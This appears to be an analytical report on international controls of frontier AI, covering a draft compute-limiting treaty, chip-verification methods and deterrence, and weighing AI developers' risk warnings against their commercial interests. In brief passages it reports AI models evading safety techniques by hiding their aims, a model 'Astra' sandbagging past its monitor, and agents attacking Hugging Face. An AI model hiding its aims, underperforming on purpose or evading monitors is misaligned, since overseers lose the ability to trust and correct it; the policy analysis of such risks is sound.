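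New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but it already accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the NPT. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement.

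Limits on chips would fail if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues put this progress at a factor of three a year, so a model that takes $C$ operations today would take only $T$ operations after

$$\frac{\log(C/T)}{\log 3}$$

years. For a model that now takes 10^25 operations, that is just over two years to get down to the 10^24 limit. The draft therefore prohibits or controls research on more efficient training, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. It bans teaching and publishing prohibited research as well as doing it. Work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis could continue.

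Governments would enforce this by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They cite as precedent a 1946 American law that made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because when the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb in 1979, it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violated free speech.

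Counting researchers has also become a weaker method since 2025. Anthropic says its models now lead about a quarter of its research and development work, and inspectors cannot monitor models through career interviews. The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could speed up AI research very much. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once models can do this, a treaty must also control how people use them, which would require more invasive monitoring. Given what Anthropic reports, a treaty signed now would probably need those controls from the start.

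### Enforcement and exit

If a country broke the treaty, the others would normally begin with trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", which include hacking a project to sabotage it, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. Other members would agree in advance not to retaliate. Countries outside the treaty would be targets too, though they would not have agreed to this.

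A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues wanted to prevent a repeat of what North Korea did when it left the NPT and then tested a bomb. A government determined to leave might refuse to give up its chips, and the treaty would then depend on the threat of force.

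An executive council would run all this, with the United States and China as its first members. It would appoint the head of the technical body, and each member could veto that body's decisions. The council could act only if all its members agreed, which is a serious flaw when one of them is suspected of a violation. If China had evidence of a secret data centre in Nevada and asked for a "challenge inspection", a visit at short notice, the United States could block it. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it.

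China would still have its satellites, spies and informants, and the draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. The draft also gives both countries all the information the technical body collects. But those sources might only deepen a suspicion that an inspection could have resolved.

### Checking what a data centre has trained

Verifying a treaty requires knowing where the chips are, whether they are training a model, and whether the developer is telling the truth about which model it trained. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 methods by readiness, and the ones a treaty needs most are generally the least mature.

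| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Which machines are there | Usable now |
| Monitoring of electricity use | That a large computing site exists | Usable now |
| Chip register | Who should have each chip | Near-term |
| Location signals | How far a chip can be from a known server | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
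| Classification of workloads | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now if the operator cooperates; near-term if it does not |
| Counters on the chips | How many operations a training run took | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Which computation produced a model | Needs research |
| Joint cryptographic approval | That every government agreed to a training run | Speculative |

Chip location is the most elegant of these. A trusted server sends a coded question that only a particular chip has the key to answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after $t$ seconds puts the chip within a distance of

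$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key. Several dozen servers might be enough for the whole world, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

Inspectors can locate and count chips, but this does not show what the chips are doing. High electricity use does not prove that they are training AI either, because climate models also use a lot of power. Software that analyzes network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when operators were not trying to fool it. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who were.

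Proving what a developer trained is harder still. In one proposed method, the computers save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training and record which data they were using. An inspector later picks two consecutive copies, reruns the training between them and checks that the first leads to the second. Researchers have not yet made this secure and efficient enough for a treaty, and inspectors could not use even a perfect record of one training run to detect another on undeclared chips. Chips could also count their own operations, but developing tamper-resistant counters would take from 18 months to four years, and replacing enough of the world's chips would take another four years.

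Even good monitoring of large sites might miss many small ones. By the treaty's arithmetic, 100 sites with 16 H100s each could reach the 10^24 limit in about a week, using chips that cost roughly $50 million in 2025. Slow connections between the sites would delay the training, perhaps by a lot. But start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, and a government could easily afford the chips. The draft would ban research on this kind of training and monitor chip sales. These measures would probably work better against companies than against intelligence agencies.

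According to the feasibility study, verification does not have to be perfect. IAEA seals do not stop a government from opening a container, but they show if someone has opened it. Chips could similarly show if their owner had tampered with them. Time is limited, though, because inspectors can track chips only while a few factories make them, and China is working hard to build its own supply.

A treaty could start without the missing technology if governments accepted cruder methods. Scher and colleagues propose stationing inspectors permanently in data centres, as the United States does at its commercial nuclear plants. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

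### The price of a ban

Switching chips off would be expensive, and the treaty would give up other benefits too. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could grant exceptions for medicine or self-driving cars. But general-purpose AI would stop improving, perhaps for decades.

Scher and colleagues think this is worth it because even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Their case depends heavily on that number. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most put the chance lower. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand may still want strict rules for developers, but has much less reason to give up decades of better medicine and science. Delay reduces the risk only if researchers use it to learn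 how to make superintelligence safe.

The treaty would concentrate power as well. The Baruch Plan failed partly because the Soviet Union thought it favoured the United States. The draft treaty avoids this problem by giving the United States and China equal vetoes, but it leaves every other country in much the position the Soviet Union feared. The council can amend the treaty for all members by itself, while countries outside the council can only make recommendations. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, proposes a system centred on the UN, which would give smaller countries more influence but would also give many more governments a chance to delay an urgent decision.

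Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. That is a good reason to have a treaty, but it doesn't justify letting two governments rewrite the treaty without asking anyone else. The draft could give other members a vote on amendments without slowing down inspections.

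No government has endorsed the plan, and Scher and colleagues do not expect quick adoption. They describe smaller steps, starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Later, the two countries would warn each other before very large training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

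### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, assumes that rival countries will not trust each other enough for a ban. It argues that a government that saw another country about to build a superintelligence would sabotage the project for fear of permanent domination. The government might begin with spying and covert hacking, then attack the data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the site. Knowing this should deter each side from trying to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They propose combining it with controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and with investment in American competitiveness.

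Deterrence has an advantage over the treaty because no country has to sign anything. It also suits the two countries that matter most, since each would prefer no superintelligence to its rival's.

But nuclear deterrence depends on signals that are hard to mistake, such as a missile launch or an explosion. A training run that will produce a superintelligence may look the same from outside as one that will produce a slightly better chatbot, and even the developer may not know which it has. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. Sabotage might also achieve less than a nuclear strike, because a developer with a hidden copy of its model could resume work elsewhere.

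The greatest danger is escalation. Scher and colleagues support their article on protective actions with examples such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. None of these targets had nuclear weapons. An American strike on a data centre in China, or a Chinese strike on one in Texas, would be an attack on a nuclear power, which might retaliate after the first casualties even if it had promised not to.

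The treaty and the deterrence strategy both rely on the threat of force, but they differ in how much each government would know before using it. Under the treaty, inspectors would already be inside the declared data centres, and an accused country would have five days to explain itself. Under deterrence alone, each government would have to rely on its spies. Scher and colleagues recommend advance notice of large training runs and a hotline between the officials responsible for AI. Both measures would make a mistaken attack less likely under either plan, and the United States and China could set them up without agreeing on a ban.

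## Developers' warnings and their commercial interests

When OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence in May 2023, it was also selling ChatGPT and lobbying to lighten the EU's AI Act. Several of the best-known warnings about AI come from people in this position, who know more about the technology than most officials do and have a great deal to gain or lose from the rules.

### What four executives warn about

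In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, published in October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described AI as a "real and mysterious creature" that its makers do not fully understand. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to lead Microsoft's AI division, wrote two essays that year, *Seemingly Conscious AI Is Coming* and *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) described five risks to civilisation, and Amodei returned to the subject that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

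| Text | Danger stressed | Remedy | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Models that copy themselves, escape or help people do serious harm | Licences for models above a capability threshold | OpenAI and its largest rivals |
| Clark, 2025 | Systems that nobody fully understands and that help to build their successors | Public pressure on developers to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned models | All large developers |
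| Suleyman, August 2025 | People believing that chatbots are conscious and deserve rights | Design rules against making AI seem like a person | Makers of companion chatbots, and developers that study the welfare of their models |
| Suleyman, November 2025 | Superintelligence with unlimited autonomy | Systems with firm limits, built for fields such as medicine | Developers of more autonomous systems |
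| Amodei, January 2026 | Rogue AI, weapons, AI-enabled dictatorship and economic disruption, among others | Transparency laws, controls on chip exports, limits on surveillance | Large developers, chipmakers, Chinese developers, governments |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI that improves itself; swarms of agents that take over the internet | Outside evaluators inside each company, then limits on the pace of progress | All frontier developers |

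The developers' proposed remedies tend to suit their own businesses. Microsoft was developing medical AI when Suleyman recommended building superintelligence for medicine. Controls on chip exports harm Nvidia and Chinese developers far more than they harm Anthropic. Clark's proposal would bind Anthropic as much as anyone, although Anthropic already published more of this information than most of its rivals.

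Altman's proposed remedy has changed the most. In May 2025, two years after asking for licences, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 he agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give outside evaluators access, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

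Amodei also changed his mind. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* that in January he thought a slowdown was basically impossible, as autocracies would carry on without the democracies. By September he wanted one, because AI had been speeding up AI research since the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't learn much about alignment from the weak models of that time. He compares studying them to doing human psychology on bacteria. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

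He wants companies to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development. Those countries would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first of these steps alone. Puel calls its measures modest but says they were the first that any laboratory had promised without waiting for others. They were not the first, because Anthropic had earlier made a more demanding promise to pause, which it has since abandoned.

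### Three explanations

One explanation is that the warnings are advertising, because a product that might take over the internet also sounds capable of handling a company's accounts. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. If this explanation is right, companies would be expected to emphasize how powerful their models are, keep quiet about embarrassing faults, and warn less when a warning would put customers off.

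Another explanation is regulatory capture, in which a company asks for rules because they will hurt its rivals more than itself. Such a company would likely favour rules that are expensive to follow, oppose exemptions for small firms, and want a regulator it can influence.

Executives may believe their warnings but give way to competition. If so, we would expect them to have begun warning before they had anything to sell, and to say much the same in private. We would also expect them to support rules that bind everyone, take precautions alone when the burden is small, and drop the burdensome ones when a rival catches up.

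James O'Sullivan (2025) argues in the *Noema* essay *The Politics of Superintelligence* that this argument about motives misses the point, because predicting superintelligence is a political act whether or not the speaker believes the prediction. In his view, such predictions present a few technologists as the only people who can manage the future, and they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

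O'Sullivan's argument explains why frontier laws concentrate on catastrophe and leave out most everyday harms. But everyday harms are also getting attention, since nine American states are suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Warnings about superintelligence have also led tens of thousands of people to demand a ban on building it, which the companies did not want. O'Sullivan is right that a sincere warning can still give its author too much influence over the response.

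### Lobbying

| Dispute | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lobbied in 2022 against treating general-purpose models as high-risk; signed the Code of Practice in 2025 | Signed the Code of Practice in 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Opposed it in August 2024 | Withheld support in July 2024 unless legislators amended it; judged in August that its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
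| California's SB 53 | Asked in August 2025 for compliance with federal or EU arrangements to count as compliance | Endorsed it in September 2025 |
| Preemption of state laws | Asked the White House for relief from state laws in March 2025 | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025; by October 2026 had drafted a federal bill with broad preemption |

OpenAI's conduct in Europe is awkward for the company because its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in May 2023 to require licences for AI. Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Time, 2023) made public a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. In that paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. Also in May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI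 Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

These positions can be reconciled, because Altman wanted licences for more powerful models and lighter rules for the ones he was selling. But this suited OpenAI, because the expensive duties would always begin with some later model. It is poor evidence of regulatory capture, since OpenAI was trying to escape a burden rather than impose one on a smaller rival.

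In July 2024 Anthropic asked the sponsor of California's SB 1047 to drop a proposed state agency and to penalise developers mainly after a catastrophe, not for inadequate precautions beforehand. Legislators made many of the changes, and Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, omits these events and writes that the company publicly opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53.

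The amendments made the bill cheaper to comply with for Anthropic and for everyone else. A company intent on regulatory capture would have liked the agency and the early penalties, because a start-up would struggle more to handle them.

### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's reply

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded on X to Clark's essay by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

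Amodei replied a week later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He said that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for smaller developers, and that it would lose money by harming start-ups because tens of thousands of them buy access to Claude. He added that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had turned to California because Congress was moving too slowly.

This is a good answer for start-ups, but it doesn't address large rivals. A company that already follows a rule has the least to change when the rule becomes law. Anthropic had been publishing a safety framework for two years when California made such frameworks compulsory. It was the first to accept evaluators with employee-like access, and it now wants a law requiring them. Perhaps Anthropic chose sensible precautions early and would like others to adopt them. The law would help Anthropic either way, so its support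 isn't evidence of which motive is stronger.

The federal bill Anthropic drafted in 2026 fits the charge better. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the leaked text as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thinks it may have been no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The draft did not contradict Anthropic's 2025 objection, which was to removing state laws without a federal replacement. But a company that helps write the replacement has more control over its obligations than one that must satisfy several legislatures.

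Berkowitz reports that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei in September of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Amodei's three steps do not include a ban on open models, but limiting the speed of AI development would still help whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. The company was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei himself says an advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

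Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He published it on 30 November, weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress, as Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The timing also invited suspicion, although anyone who sincerely wanted a law would choose the same moment.

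### Political spending

According to federal disclosures, OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Both still spent far less than Meta, which spent about $24 million in 2024.

Much larger sums go into elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The committee supports light national regulation instead of state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

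The money therefore went to opposite sides. If AI companies generally wanted strict rules to hurt their competitors, the larger sum should have gone to candidates who favour them. Anthropic's donation is harder to interpret, because a company might have made it to get either safe rules or rules that favour its own business.

Brockman's donations matter for judging OpenAI. Altman endorsed slowing frontier AI development in September 2026, but a year earlier Brockman, the company's president, had helped launch a committee that campaigns against legislators who might require such a slowdown.

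### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share prospectus, known as an S-1, on 1 June 2026. It published the full filing on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. A prospectus is useful evidence because American law lets people who buy newly issued shares sue over a material omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

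That law also encourages companies to mention every conceivable danger. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's section on risk runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing and 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker not generally seen as a threat to humanity. The length of a risk section is therefore weak evidence that a company's technology is dangerous or that the company is being candid.

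The content is more informative. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some of its own staff share this concern, reports Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also disclosed that:

- its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage that work or the training of later models;
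- the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their aims, and the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are;
- the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The first and last of these could be read as boasts about powerful technology, but the second is an admission that the seller may become worse at telling whether its product is safe. The advertising explanation would not predict that admission. But lawyers draft these sections to prevent lawsuits, and a company may include an unflattering fact because concealing it would cost more.

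Anthropic also told investors something different from what Amodei told the public. In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Six weeks later, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the core of the business plan was to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing, along with its willingness to pay for safety. Amodei himself puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, which is much more alarming than the filing's "could".

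This contrast is the best evidence for the competition explanation. Anthropic told investors that it was commercially necessary to do something Amodei had said perhaps nobody should do, though it did not deny to them that this was dangerous.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains instead that the filing covers little of the risk to people other than investors. He proposes a second prospectus addressed to the public. Securities law explains the omission. In the passages Ortutay quotes, each time Anthropic describes rogue AI or inadequate safeguards, it adds that they could harm its business. The state frontier laws require some of what Chakravorti wants, but investors still have a much stronger right to sue over what a company leaves out than the public does.

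Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept evaluators but not slow down on its own. A month later it slowed down a little. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei's proposed law would require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long, which the competition explanation also predicts.

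The shares rose about 8 percent that morning, to $98.85. In *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the Associated Press had put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, so the rise was worth about $130 billion. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious sacrifice, although share prices move for many reasons and one morning's trading is weak evidence.

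### How companies influence policy

Companies can influence officials without corruption, because officials often depend on them for expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition of regulatory capture, which includes any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That would cover almost all successful lobbying. Capture in the usual, narrower sense is harder to prove, because people disagree about which rules serve the public.

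Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. They counted how many interviews mentioned each channel of influence.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: influencing which problems officials consider | 15 |
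| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, for example by funding research | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials and the public learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials defer to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Sacks worries instead that a company will get rules that are too strict. The study counts perceptions and does not measure whether any company changed a law. Seventeen people are also too few to say much about how common each channel is.

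*A Bias Towards Business?* by Jason and Susan Yackee (2006), cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments. Comments from businesses influenced the final rules, while comments from others generally did not. None of the rules concerned AI, but the companies that train frontier models would presumably have at least the same advantage.

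Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety evaluations and similar techniques to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The White House's unpublished testing framework may be an example.

A strong regulator would not necessarily solve the problem. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers could capture a central AI agency, and that professions threatened by AI could too. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies might press it to keep AI out of their work. This is a fair warning, but private auditors whom developers choose and pay are also vulnerable to capture.

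### What the critics have to gain

People who accuse developers of self-interest usually have interests of their own. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. He denied having a conflict of interest and had government ethics waivers. Palihapitiya was an early backer of the AI chip company Groq. Nvidia opposes export controls on chips it sells, and Meta, which had built its AI strategy around open models, argued against restricting them.

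Supporters have interests as well. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right". Berkowitz points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Musk also owns a rival developer, which might welcome a slower race if that gave it time to catch up.

Some of the donors who fund AI safety campaigns own shares in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic, is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which has paid for much of the research and advocacy on AI safety. Karnofsky, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In 2025, OpenAI aggressively investigated such connections. During the debate over SB 53, it subpoenaed Encode, a small group that supported the bill, and said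 it wanted to know whether Musk was behind OpenAI's critics. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, called this intimidation.

Not all of these ties suggest a commercial motive. The Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit superintelligence, which would severely damage Anthropic's business plan and presumably the value of Tallinn's investment. Karpf, a professor who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, has no obvious financial stake in which developer succeeds.

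### How to weigh an interested source

Having an interest in the outcome does not make someone's argument wrong. Nearly everyone in this debate has such an interest, including people who contradict each other. An argument depends on its premises and on whether the conclusion follows from them. When Amodei argues that more capable models need better safeguards, readers can check his reasoning without knowing what he owns. His interest matters when he asks them to take something on trust, such as how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating.

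Probability theory makes this more exact. A warning should change people's opinion according to how much more likely the speaker is to give it when the danger is real:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{danger})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{no danger})}.$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. An independent tester would raise the alarm 80 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it were not. An alarm is therefore 8 times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it raises the probability of danger to 47 percent. The developer, which likes publicity, would warn 90 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 60 percent of the time if it were not. Its warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it raises the probability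 to about 14 percent.

A developer's warning about its own product is weak evidence of danger, but it is not evidence of safety. People who become less worried because they see the warning as hype are making a mistake, unless they think the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger.

Four checks help to show how far to trust a particular statement. The best is independent confirmation. Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up AI research does fairly well on this check, because METR reached a similar conclusion and the UK's AI Security Institute also thinks recursive self-improvement has come closer. But the confirmation is only partly independent, because METR relied on Anthropic's data and Anthropic redacted the report.

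Statements against interest also deserve extra weight. OpenAI admitted that its monitor usually failed to catch Astra underperforming on purpose, a result that does not help promote its products. But it is hard to tell which statements are against a company's interest. Admitting a weakness in a prospectus protects a company from lawsuits, and admitting one in a safety report may build a reputation for honesty.

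Actions that hurt a company's business are harder to fake than warnings. Anthropic's clearest example is its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company's IPO filing also warns of "political backlash" over its safety positions, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

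The dispute is strong evidence that Anthropic will lose business for some principles. It is weaker evidence that the company would do so to prevent loss of control, since it withdrew its most expensive promise on that danger the same month. OpenAI's summer pause in training was also costly, though it came only after the attack on Hugging Face. An employee who resigns over safety shortly before a share offering, as one did at Anthropic in September, may give up proportionally more than either company has.

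The last check is whether developers say the same thing in private. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. He added that their laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation". The email, which became public years later through Musk's lawsuit, suggests that Altman's concern was sincere, since he had no customers to impress when he wrote it. But competition was already part of his reasoning, and nine years later OpenAI opposed SB 1047.

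Officials can apply these checks to each claim a company makes, and they should assess its warning about a danger separately from the remedy it proposes. METR's findings support Amodei's view that AI research is speeding up, but they do not show that 60 to 90 days is the right wait before using a new model for research, or that Congress should override state laws in exchange. The proposed law would bind Anthropic, so officials need estimates on those questions from people who would not have to comply with it.
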